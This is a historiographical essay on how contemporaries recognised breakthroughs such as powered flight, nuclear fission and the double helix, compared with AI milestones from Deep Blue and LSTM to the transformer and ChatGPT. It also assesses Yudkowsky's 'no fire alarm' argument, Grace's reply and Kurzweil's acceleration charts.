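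1919 is a weak choice of turning point because no particular event happened then. It appears in the figures partly because the main series gives values for 1909, 1919 and 1929. David and Wright compare annual figures for output per hour, which grew by 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 and 5.1% a year in 1919–1929. Their comparison leaves out the war years, so the true turning point could be a few years earlier.

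The change in trend was also hard to see afterwards. The economist Solomon Fabricant drew attention to it in his introduction to John Kendrick's 1961 study of American productivity, some forty years after the change began. In 1999 David and Wright wrote that economists and historians had often overlooked it. Later observers knew how electrification had turned out, but they could see the change only after someone had assembled the statistics and looked for it.

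The same choice arises for the Industrial Revolution. The patents of 1769 make a convenient starting point, but Crafts estimates that steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1800. On his figures, productivity growth across the whole economy did not reach 1% a year until 1831–1860. A historian of invention would say that an engineer who picked out Watt's patent in 1769 had chosen correctly. A historian interested in living standards might instead choose the 1830s or 1840s, which would give the engineer no single event to pick.

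## How powered flight, nuclear fission and the double helix were received

Powered flight, nuclear fission and the structure of DNA each have a date, unlike the industrialisation of Britain, and people wrote about each of them within weeks. Writers still disagree about whether contemporaries recognised their importance, partly because these writers treat specialists, newspapers and the public as one audience.

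### From Kitty Hawk to Le Mans

In the summer of 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. It produced about a third of the lift they expected from published tables, and Wilbur told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. Two years later the brothers were flying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, uses the remark in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue that even the people closest to an invention can think it is decades away.

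The remark shows that Wilbur was discouraged, but it is poor evidence of what he predicted. He told the story at a dinner in Paris in November 1908, when he was famous and could easily laugh at himself. In other versions he said "not in our lifetime" or "not in a thousand years". His pessimism also followed a particular setback. In the autumn of 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel and made their own tables, and by the end of 1902 they had a glider they could control.

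On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four powered flights in front of five local people. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. The next day a newspaper in Norfolk, Virginia, reported on its front page that they had flown three miles, and got most of the details wrong. The brothers gave the Associated Press an accurate statement in January, but few editors followed it up.

Editors had some reason to doubt that two bicycle makers from Ohio had succeeded where Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had failed. Langley had spent $50,000 of the War Department's money, and nine days before the flights his machine had crashed into the Potomac River for the second time that autumn. After the first crash, The New York Times had suggested that a working machine might take one million to ten million years.

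In May 1904 the Wrights invited reporters to a pasture near Dayton, Ohio. The engine misfired, the machine barely left the ground, and the reporters lost interest. Amos Root, who sold beekeeping supplies, came that September and saw the brothers fly their first complete circle. He published an accurate report in his magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*, on 1 January 1905. Root compared the brothers to Columbus and wrote that they probably had hardly a glimpse of what their discovery would bring. He recognised that the flight was important and that nobody could yet know why, which is about as much as a contemporary can do if Danto is right.

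Specialists took longer to agree. Octave Chanute, an engineer and glider expert who had advised the Wright brothers, saw them fly in October 1904. A year later the brothers flew 24 miles in 39 minutes. But the US Army, which had paid for Langley's machine, turned down their offers in 1905. In January 1906 Scientific American doubted the long flights, reasoning that American reporters would surely have found out about them. The magazine then wrote to witnesses and changed its mind after eleven confirmed the story.

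The Wrights made their claims hard to check by not flying between October 1905 and May 1908, to protect their design while they looked for buyers. Some French aviators believed them and others suspected a bluff. On 8 August 1908 Wilbur flew for less than two minutes at a racecourse near Le Mans, banking and turning with more control than any European had achieved. Léon Delagrange, a leading French pilot, conceded that the French were beaten. Crowds arrived within days, and in September Orville flew publicly near Washington. Most people learned that flight was practical almost five years after the first flight, and nearly three years after the brothers had shown their neighbours that they could stay in the air for half an hour.

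### Fission and the physicists' disagreement

Yudkowsky also cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who he says called net energy from fission "moonshine" in 1933. Nobody had discovered fission by then. Rutherford was talking about the methods he knew, in which physicists fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they got back. He was right about those methods, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find another.

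Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech. By his own later account, he soon saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If a neutron could make an atom release energy and two neutrons, the reaction could spread to two more atoms, then four, then eight. After about 80 doublings, this chain reaction would reach as many atoms as a kilogram of uranium contains.

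Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would work and spent years investigating the wrong ones. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that it no longer needed to keep the patent secret.

That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934 but, like Darwin in the glacial valley, did not recognise what they were seeing. They thought they had made new elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested, also in 1934, that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone pursued the idea.

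Once physicists had the concept of nuclear fission, they saw its importance almost immediately. Niels Bohr announced the discovery at a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939, and several American laboratories reproduced the result within days. Bohr explained in a letter to Nature, *Disintegration of Heavy Nuclei*, that he was commenting because of the discovery's "extreme importance". American newspapers reported fission before the end of January.

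Physicists disagreed about whether fission could sustain a chain reaction. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that it could not. The story comes from Szilard's recollections, in which Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and then said he meant 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

When Fermi gave his 10% estimate, nobody had measured whether splitting uranium released spare neutrons. A few weeks later, in March, teams in New York and Paris, including Fermi's own, found that it did. Estimating 10% before that crucial measurement was not a blunder, and a single estimate cannot show whether Fermi was too pessimistic in general. Yudkowsky adds that in about 1940 Fermi still thought fission power might be fifty years away, but says he did not keep the citation.

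Bohr had a different reason for doubt. He argued in February 1939 that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, a form that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and separating it looked impossibly expensive. At an American Physical Society meeting that April, physicists argued about whether a small amount of uranium could blow up a large area, and The New York Times reported the argument the next day. A careful newspaper reader that spring knew the main thing the physicists knew, which was that a terrible weapon might be possible but physicists disagreed about whether it would work.

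Secrecy then kept specialists' findings from everyone else. Szilard had asked physicists in early 1939 to stop publishing, but the Paris team refused. By 1940 American physicists were withholding results. Around the beginning of that year, Frisch, by then in Britain, wrote a review article reassuring chemists that a bomb would be prohibitively expensive, if not impossible. In March he and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. The article was published, but the British government kept the calculation secret.

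In the summer of 1941 a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible and that the material for one could be ready by the end of 1943. Fermi's team ran the first chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Most people heard nothing of this work until the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

Secrecy could itself be a signal to an informed observer. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that British and American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that physicists there were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. His inference was safer than any drawn from the radio silence of the Japanese carriers before Pearl Harbor, which was ambiguous because ships in port are often silent. The many physicists who had been publishing on fission were unlikely to have all lost interest in such an exciting subject at once.

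### Was the double helix hailed at once?

In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA consists of two chains wound around each other. Risi and colleagues list the double helix among the discoveries that people "immediately hailed as historic", but give no source for the claim. Overbye (2004) takes nearly the opposite view in *How the Media First Missed the Story of DNA's Discovery*, writing that both journalists and biologists failed to see what had happened.

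The dates below come mainly from Overbye and from Aaron Klug's *The Discovery of the DNA Double Helix* (2004). Klug had worked with Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray photographs of DNA at King's College London were essential to the double helix model.

| Date in 1953 | Audience | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Customers in a Cambridge pub | Crick announced that he and Watson had found "the secret of life". |
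| Late March | Franklin | She accepted the model at once, which amazed Watson. |
| 25 April | Readers of Nature | The journal published the model with two papers of X-ray evidence from King's. |
| 15 May | British newspaper readers | The News Chronicle reported it after a talk by the head of the Cambridge laboratory. |
| 16 May | New York Times readers, perhaps | A six-paragraph article seems to have appeared only in an early edition. |
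| Early June | Biologists at a meeting on Long Island | Geneticists and researchers on bacterial viruses welcomed the model. |
| 13 June | New York Times readers | The paper compared DNA's importance to biologists with uranium's to nuclear physicists. |

The comparison with uranium summed up well why the subject mattered, but the article appeared on page 8, according to the Online Library Learning Center's *DNA in the News*. Its author also missed that Watson had described the model a week earlier, a train ride from New York.

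The chemist Linus Pauling is an especially useful witness because he had competed with Watson and Crick and lost. Pauling (1953), in *Letter from Linus Pauling to Max Delbrück. April 20, 1953*, wrote that he was "very deeply impressed" by their structure. He thought there was a chance they were wrong, but not a large one. He wrote five days before Nature published the paper, so neither its later fame nor press coverage of it can have influenced him.

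The evidence on other scientists appears to conflict. The historian Robert Olby described the reception as a quiet debut, and Overbye reports that Olby found only seven of 20 articles on DNA in Nature that year mentioned the double helix. The count slightly understates the response, since some of the 20 presumably appeared before the double helix was published on 25 April. But it may also overstate the response. Nature published seven papers on DNA's structure and function that year, and six came from Cambridge and King's. If these are the same seven, almost nobody else in the journal was using the model.

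*Revisiting the "Quiet Debut" of the Double Helix* (Gingras, 2010) disputes the idea that scientists neglected the discovery. Gingras found that papers in a wide range of journals cited Watson and Crick's first article from the year it appeared, and that it received many more citations than the average paper of the time. Most people working on the subject could still have left it out, because the average paper receives very few citations. Gingras shows that the article was not ignored at first and recognized only much later, but citation counts don't measure whether scientists considered it historic.

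Many biochemists were unconvinced, and Klug says that most of them still thought genes were made of protein. Arthur Kornberg, who would discover the enzyme that copies DNA, later said that the double helix did not affect his work until 1956. Such people were slow to see the structure's importance, but they were not unreasonable. In *A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid* (1953), Watson and Crick claimed only that the structure had features of "considerable biological interest". Crick later explained that they kept their famous hint about how genes are copied brief because Watson worried that the model might be wrong.

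Proof of the double helix came in stages. By July 1953 Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling had shown that their measurements fitted two chains. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl showed that the chains separate and each serves as a template for a new one, as Watson and Crick had predicted. The X-ray group at King's needed about seven years to test the structure rigorously, and Klug thinks one could date the formal proof to 1979.

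Risi and colleagues are therefore roughly right about a small group of geneticists and structural chemists, who recognised the discovery within weeks, but wrong about most biochemists, the newspapers and the public. Olby's description fits these larger groups better, provided "quiet" doesn't mean "ignored".

### Why Yudkowsky expects no fire alarm

Yudkowsky uses flight and fission in an argument about AGI that starts from a 1968 experiment. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke.

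Yudkowsky thinks that people in a group hide their worry to avoid looking foolish, and then mistake one another's calm for evidence of safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but he thinks it gets people to leave because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will be embarrassed to go.

He argues that nothing will do this for AGI before it arrives:

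1. Experts often think a technology is decades away a few years before it appears, because not knowing how to build something feels much the same at two years' distance as at fifty.
2. The arrival date depends on what the leading group knows, and everyone else knows less.
3. Researchers judge how hard a problem is by using today's tools, and future tools will make it easier.
4. Any success short of AGI may only show that the task needed less intelligence than people had thought. Many people drew that lesson about chess when a computer beat the world champion in 1997.
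5. People will therefore be able to dispute every sign that AGI is near, and no sign will make it common knowledge.

He also doubts that experts who call AGI distant base their estimates on a model of progress. At one conference he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He cites a survey in which one group of AI researchers gave even odds that machines could take over all occupations within 121 years, while another group gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task within 44 years. Readers of the essay pointed out that the first group had first estimated when several individual occupations would be automated, which may have pushed their answer later.

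The fourth step is the most convincing and does not depend on history. The historical cases give mixed support to the first step, which relies on them heavily. Wilbur Wright's remark is a later recollection of what he said in a bad week, and Fermi gave his 10% estimate before anyone had made the crucial measurement. Fermi's later estimate of fifty years would be better support, but Yudkowsky has no source for it. Fission supports the second step much better. From 1940 until 1945 the physicists on the project knew that a bomb was increasingly likely, while an outsider who read everything available would have learned little beyond the arguments of 1939.

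The demonstrations at Le Mans and the bombing of Hiroshima made it common knowledge that flight and nuclear weapons had already arrived. Yudkowsky's claim is about warnings, so these events are not counterexamples to it. But his conclusion is stronger than his premises support. If most signs are open to dispute, an undisputed one is unlikely, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

### Grace's reply

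Grace, an AI researcher who led the survey that Yudkowsky cites, has no firm view on whether AGI will have a fire alarm, but she doubts that it matters much because people rarely escape danger thanks to an alarm (Grace 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm rang. She thinks real alarms work mostly by waking people, by making an unbearable noise, or because someone in authority insists that everyone leave.

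More often, she argues, concern builds gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another goes to look, and a few people accept the embarrassment of raising the problem early. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. In one of her examples, small groups of scientists were worried about the ozone layer before an official American report in 1976 led to bans on the chemicals responsible. In another, biologists became concerned about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms, without any single event settling the matter.

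Grace and Yudkowsky agree that fear of looking foolish makes people less cautious than they should be. They disagree about whether the evidence and the public discussion will keep changing before AGI arrives. A person can reasonably decide to act later if both will keep changing, but someone who waits for a clearer sign will never act if people remain equally uncertain almost until the end.

Grace says she does not know enough about nuclear weapons to judge them, but the early history of fission fits her account quite well. Szilard acted on a possibility that Fermi put at 10%. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and Roosevelt set up a committee. A few brave people had started a response even though no event had made the danger obvious to everyone. But the response was slow. The committee's first grant for experiments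 was only $6,000, and the United States did not commit itself to a large project until more than two years later.

### Announced breakthroughs that came to nothing

Yudkowsky chose cases in which an expert was pessimistic and the technology soon arrived. Grace chose risks that people did become concerned about, and describes them as cases she knows something about. Neither list can show how often the pattern occurs. To estimate that, Yudkowsky would also need to count the technologies that experts correctly expected to arrive, such as the Moon landing, and those that took even longer than the pessimists thought. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release controlled fusion energy within twenty years. A forecast of fifty years would have been closer, but pessimistic forecasts of that kind are rarely retold. Grace would need to count the warnings that nobody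 took up.

The same problem affects judgements about whether contemporaries were too sceptical. Doubting the Wrights looks foolish only if we leave out the other announcements that a sceptic had to judge. These five, two of them from the same fields as fission and the double helix, turned out to be partly or wholly wrong:

| Announcement | Early reception | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| N-rays, a new form of radiation (1903) | Dozens of scientists reported seeing their effects. | In 1904 a visitor secretly removed part of the apparatus, and the observers still saw them. |
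| Fermi's elements heavier than uranium (1934) | They formed part of the work that won him the 1938 Nobel Prize. | Hahn and Strassmann's discovery showed that the supposed elements were largely fragments of split uranium. |
| Pauling's three-chain model of DNA (February 1953) | Watson and Crick feared that he had beaten them. | They saw that its chemistry was impossible. |
| Fusion in ZETA, a British machine (January 1958) | John Cockcroft, the director of the laboratory that built it, said he was 90% certain. | The researchers withdrew the claim within four months. |
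| Cold fusion in a jar of water (March 1989) | It made front pages around the world. | Most laboratories that tried could not reproduce it. |

Langley's machine was another of these failures, although no one had time to celebrate it first. An editor in 1903 who believed every report of a great discovery would have accepted N-rays along with the Wrights' flight. Cockcroft's confidence in ZETA proved as mistaken as Fermi's doubt. Both were leading physicists, and both gave odds of nine to one, Cockcroft in favour and Fermi against.

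Early press attention was a poor guide to lasting importance in these cases. Cold fusion received far more coverage in a week than the double helix did in a year. The table can't be used to estimate what share of announcements fail, since N-rays and the other failures were included because they failed, just as flight and fission are in Yudkowsky's essay because they succeeded. An unbiased estimate would need a list of announcements drawn up before anyone knew the results.

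### Seeing, checking and using a result

The cases differ in how easily people could see a result, who could check it and how soon anyone used it.

| | Powered flight | Nuclear fission | Double helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an observer could see | A man flying | Pulses on an instrument | A model based on X-ray patterns |
| Who could check it | Anyone at the field, when the Wrights were flying | Any well-equipped physics laboratory | A few X-ray specialists, and more biologists after 1958 |
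| First major use | Military and sporting aircraft from 1909 | Bombs in 1945 | Genetic engineering from the 1970s |
| When specialists accepted it | Between 1904 and 1908 | Within weeks | Within weeks for some, years for others |
| When most of the public knew | 1908 | 1939 for the discovery, 1945 for the bomb | Gradually, after the 1962 Nobel Prize |

How quickly specialists accepted a result seems to have depended more on whether they could check it themselves than on how easy it was to see. Flight was by far the easiest result to see, yet specialists argued about it for longer than they did about fission. A beekeeper could judge a flight from the edge of a pasture, but only if he was there on the right day. Fission was invisible without instruments, but dozens of laboratories already had them and could check the result without the discoverers' permission.

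Practical use finally convinced people outside the field, but it could take a long time. The National Library of Medicine's *The Discovery of the Double Helix, 1951-1953* credits the discovery with helping to produce the techniques behind today's biotechnology industry. Klug argues more cautiously that the industry depended on later tools for reading, cutting and joining DNA, and did not stem directly from knowing the structure. Anyone who called the double helix historic in 1953 because it would transform medicine would have been relying on tools that had not yet been invented.

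When an AI company releases a model, millions of people can try it, much as the crowds at Le Mans could watch Wilbur Wright fly. When it announces a result from a model it has not released, outsiders are more like the readers of 1906, who had to decide whether to believe two inventors with something to sell.

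## What counted as a milestone in AI, then and now

Newspapers have announced breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s, usually after a public contest or demonstration. Today's systems build at least as much on technical papers that hardly anyone outside the field read when they came out as on those publicized breakthroughs. Pairs of events from about the same time show how the attention each event got then compares with the credit it gets now.

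### Chess and LSTM in 1997

On 11 May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had built largely by hand, with advice from grandmasters. Newsweek had put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". That summer the engineers collected the $100,000 Fredkin Prize, offered since 1980 for the first machine to beat a world champion.

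Six months after the match, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a paper on long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that handles sequences such as speech. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Earlier networks for sequences learned by passing an error signal back through the sequence, but the signal usually faded on the way. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, only about 0.00003 of it is left after 100 steps, and the network can't learn that an early word affects a late one. LSTM's memory cells multiply the signal by 1 instead, so it doesn't fade, and its gates learn when to store or release information.

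In 1997, "Long Short-Term Memory" was a better guide to where AI was going than Deep Blue's chess match against Garry Kasparov, though the paper, which introduced LSTM networks, made no headlines. By 2016 Google was using LSTM networks for speech recognition and translation, whereas Deep Blue's method had led to little outside games.

LSTM's rank has also changed. In 2016 a historian could reasonably have called it the foundation of machine language processing. A few years later most new language systems used the transformer instead, and LSTM now looks more like an important predecessor.

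### Go and the transformer

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, four games to one. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and it searched ahead from the most promising moves. The networks were trained on human games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. DeepMind estimated that more than 200 million people watched the match. Within days the South Korean government announced an AI research fund of about $860 million.

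The transformer paper appeared fifteen months later. LSTM networks process a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer processes all the words together and calculates how much each word should draw on every other. That makes training much easier to spread across many chips. The transformer's eight inventors tested it mainly on translation, where it beat the best earlier English–German systems by a clear but modest margin. The conference now called NeurIPS accepted the paper for a poster session and gave its three best-paper awards to other papers.

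Specialists recognised the transformer as a useful tool within about a year and a half. Researchers crowded round the poster for "Attention Is All You Need" until the session closed, according to Steven Levy's history of the paper in Wired, and by the end of 2018 both OpenAI and Google had built influential language models on the transformer. Few of these specialists could have known that it would lead to a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

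AlphaGo has held up better as a milestone than Deep Blue. DeepMind went on to develop AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). AlphaGo also convinced many governments and investors that neural networks were worth funding. Hassabis dates the modern era of AI from the AlphaGo match, but he has a stake in that judgment because he led the company that won.

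### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a May 2020 paper. The model was a transformer with 175 billion adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next word of text. When its instructions included a few examples of a task, it could often continue the pattern without further training. The paper shared the best-paper award at NeurIPS that year. The Guardian published an opinion article that its editors had assembled from the model's writing, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much".

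OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free web page on 30 November 2022. The model behind it was a descendant of GPT-3, trained further using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, but it had a million users in five days. Lichtenberg reports that the rise of competitors such as ChatGPT prompted Google to merge its two main AI laboratories in 2023.

A historian of methods would probably choose GPT-3 over ChatGPT, because most of what surprised people in ChatGPT came from scaling up and refining an approach that OpenAI had already published. A historian who followed Edgerton and looked at use would choose ChatGPT. The public paid far more attention to ChatGPT than to GPT-3, and was right to do so if use is the standard. Press attention was a much worse guide to importance in 1997, because Deep Blue had few users and few later systems built on its methods.

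### A result that specialists recognised quickly

In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to identify the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network that was wrong 15.3% of the time. The runner-up, which used older methods, was wrong 26.2% of the time.

Some computer vision experts had doubts at first, but they could not easily dismiss an eleven-point gap on a test their own field had chosen. Google bought the three researchers' new company within months, and by 2014 nearly all the leading entrants were using similar networks. The early judgment that the result was important has held up as well as any in the field, and NeurIPS gave the paper its test-of-time award in 2022.

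Other researchers could easily check the result, as with fission, and could immediately reuse the method on ordinary graphics chips. LSTM had neither advantage in 1997. Its inventors tested it on artificial puzzles, and the computers and datasets that would make it valuable did not yet exist.

### Turning points that lost importance

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. It was simulated on an IBM computer and learned after 50 tries to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such a machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

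In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what simple perceptrons could not do. A perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold t. Suppose that it should switch on when exactly one input is 1:

- With both inputs at 0 it must stay off, so t is at least 0.
- With only the first input at 1 it must switch on, so w₁ > t.
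- With only the second at 1 it must switch on, so w₂ > t.
- With both at 1 the total is w₁ + w₂, which is more than 2t and therefore more than t. It switches on when it should stay off.

No choice of weights lets a single-layer perceptron solve certain simple problems. Networks with more layers can solve them, but in 1969 there was no widely known way to train such networks, and interest in neural networks fell. Calling the perceptron historic would have seemed perceptive in 1958, but a historian in 1980 would have used it as an example of hype. Historians now treat it as an ancestor of large neural networks, even though the Navy's promises for the machine itself were all wrong.

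The reputation of Japan's Fifth Generation project has not recovered in the same way. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year, roughly $400 million programme to build computers that would use logic to reason from large stores of facts. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, warned in a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck that Japan might take over the computer industry. The project produced working machines, but few people wanted them because ordinary computers had improved so quickly. As the project ended in 1992, a New York Times headline called it Japan's "lost generation".

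Japan's Fifth Generation computer project failed, but fear of it helped prompt Britain to start the £350 million Alvey programme and the US Defense Department to begin its Strategic Computing Initiative, which paid for early self-driving vehicles. A failed project can therefore matter because of how others reacted to it, and someone judging it only by its machines would miss this.

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. It combined more than a hundred techniques for analysing questions and finding and scoring possible answers. IBM then promoted Watson as an adviser to doctors, with poor results. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a project it never used with patients, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business. Winning the quiz was an achievement, but it was weak evidence that Watson would work in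 medicine, where questions seldom have one agreed answer that a computer can look up.

### Prizes awarded ten years later

AI researchers now revisit their earlier judgements every year. The main conferences give test-of-time awards, usually to papers from ten years before. The latest winners show what people in the field currently value:

| Award | Winning work | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | Faster R-CNN (2015) | Found and labelled objects in pictures almost in real time |
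| ICLR 2026 | DCGAN (2016) | Generated realistic images |
| ICLR 2026 | DDPG (2016) | Learned continuous movements, such as a robot's, by trial and error |
| ICML 2026 | Asynchronous methods for reinforcement learning (2016) | Trained by trial and error with many copies of a program at once |
| ACL 2026 | Hale's probabilistic parser (2001) | Modelled how people process sentences |
| ACL 2026 | Work by Sennrich and colleagues (2016), among the ten-year winners | Improved machine translation |

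NeurIPS (2025) noted that its winner had more than 56,700 citations. ICLR (2026) left the choice to that year's programme chairs, who looked for a profound influence on machine learning today. ICML (2026), another large machine-learning conference, chose a paper by a team led by Volodymyr Mnih. ACL (2026), the association for research on language and computing, also honours papers from 25 years earlier, which gives work that took longer to succeed, such as LSTM, a better chance of recognition.

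None of the four winning papers at the machine-learning conferences presents a language model. Either the judges are less preoccupied with language models than the public is, or most of the papers that led to them came after the winners. If NeurIPS keeps its ten-year rule, the transformer paper will first be eligible for its award in 2027, and will almost certainly be a candidate.

NeurIPS named two outstanding papers in 2014 and two in 2015, but none of the four later won its test-of-time award. The papers from those years that did win introduced GANs (a way to generate images), a translation method built on LSTM, and Faster R-CNN.

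This comparison is a severe test of the judges. Two papers picked at random from the 414 accepted in 2014 would include one of that year's two later winners only about 1% of the time. Judges ten times better than chance would still miss both winners about nine times out of ten. The judges may also have been rewarding elegance or rigour rather than predicting influence, as the conference's reviewers often do when they score quality.

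### Who gets into Epoch's database

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, keeps a database of models going back to 1950 and marks some as notable. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the criteria, and a model needs to meet only one of them. They differ in how long an observer must wait to apply them:

| Criterion | When someone could apply it |
|---|---|
| Best performance at the time on a task of genuine interest | Usually at release |
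| Training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the most expensive model's cost if that is higher | At release, if the cost is known |
| More than a million monthly users | Often within months |
| More than 5,000 citations | Usually after several years |
| An equivalent level of historical significance | Once later work has built on it |

Staff can also add models that seem equally notable for other reasons. Under these rules, LSTM would probably not have counted as notable in 1998, because it was cheap, had no public users and few citations, and had set no record on an established test.

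Epoch included historical significance as a criterion for notable models because many advances in neural networks performed worse than rival methods when they were new but directly influenced later work. Evidence of significance includes citations in work on later notable models and discussion in textbooks. One example is SNARC, a learning machine that Minsky helped build in 1951. His theoretical work on the same subject doesn't qualify because he didn't train a model in it.

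This is a sensible way to find the ancestors of present systems, but it favours past work that resembles the present, a basis for selection that Butterfield distrusted. The database also excludes programs that do not learn, including most of the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s and the logic programs at the centre of the Fifth Generation project. Deep Blue is at best a borderline case. Epoch says that it covers machine learning, but a reader who treated its database as a history of AI would wrongly conclude that researchers had worked on little else.

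Raising the citation threshold can also remove a model from the list, even if the model hasn't changed. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* (2024) required 1,000 citations, and Epoch AI's *AI Models* still gave that figure in July 2026, although the documentation now says 5,000.

By June 2026, Epoch's database had 215 models from 1950 to 2009, about 4 a year, and 3,306 from 2010 onward, about 200 a year. Research has certainly grown, but these figures exaggerate the growth because Epoch monitors current releases every week and finds older models mainly in textbooks and reviews.

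### The emphasis of recent books

Even well-informed histories of AI differ depending on when they were written. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of the field, published *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* in 2010, two years before the ImageNet result. He gave a chapter to the Fifth Generation project and treated neural networks as one tradition among several. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) opens with the auction at which Google bought Hinton's company, then goes back to the perceptron. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), written after ChatGPT, follows the rivalry between Altman and Hassabis.

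Part of the difference is genre, since Metz and Olson are journalists writing about people and companies, but part is timing. A history of AI written in 2010 could not have been organised around Hinton's auction or ChatGPT, because both came later. By 2024, few publishers would have wanted a history organised around logic programming.

### Kurzweil's charts of accelerating milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) used lists of milestones to argue that the pace of change has been accelerating since life began. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. On logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis is a tenfold change, the points lie close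 to a straight line.

Kurzweil argued that the line did not depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists showed the same trend. Their sources included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis had collected the lists and grouped their entries into 28 milestones.

Modis (2012) rejects Kurzweil's conclusion in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* and admits that only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One had arrived without dates, which he supplied himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the other material was also weak, including an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

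The calculation also rests on a strong assumption. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones were about equally important, which gives:

change = importance / time to the next milestone

If milestones are treated as equally important, halving the gap between them doubles the measured change. But if the recent milestones are less important than the old ones, the acceleration shrinks or disappears. For example, a milestone followed by a gap of 10 years counts as ten times as much change as an earlier one followed by a gap of 100 years if the two are equally important, but as the same amount if the later one is a tenth as important.

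Modis himself asked whether the crowding was "simply a matter of perception". Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was.

A simple habit in choosing events would be enough to produce Kurzweil's line. Suppose someone lists three events from between 10 and 100 years ago, three from between 100 and 1,000, and three from between 1,000 and 10,000. The typical gaps are about 30, 300 and 3,000 years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's chart whether or not change is speeding up. Someone who chose events the same way in 1800 would get the same line, leading to 1800.

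The writer Kevin Kelly makes this objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, Kelly argues, it would have shown a singularity happening then. (Franklin had died ten years earlier, but the point stands.) Modis's dates allow a check. In the table, a straight line at the steepness of Kurzweil's chart would need the gap to be a roughly constant share of the milestone's age:

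| Milestone | Years to the next one | Share of its age in 2000 | Share of its age in 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 50% | 52% |
| Democracy, city states | 997 | 41% | 45% |
| Zero and decimals | 901 | 63% | 73% |
| Renaissance, printing | 316 | 59% | 93% |

The shares seen from 1800 are less even, but the difference would hardly show on a chart covering billions of years. Kelly is right about these milestones, which a list-maker chose two centuries later. Someone in 1800 would probably have added recent events that we have forgotten, making the line straighter.

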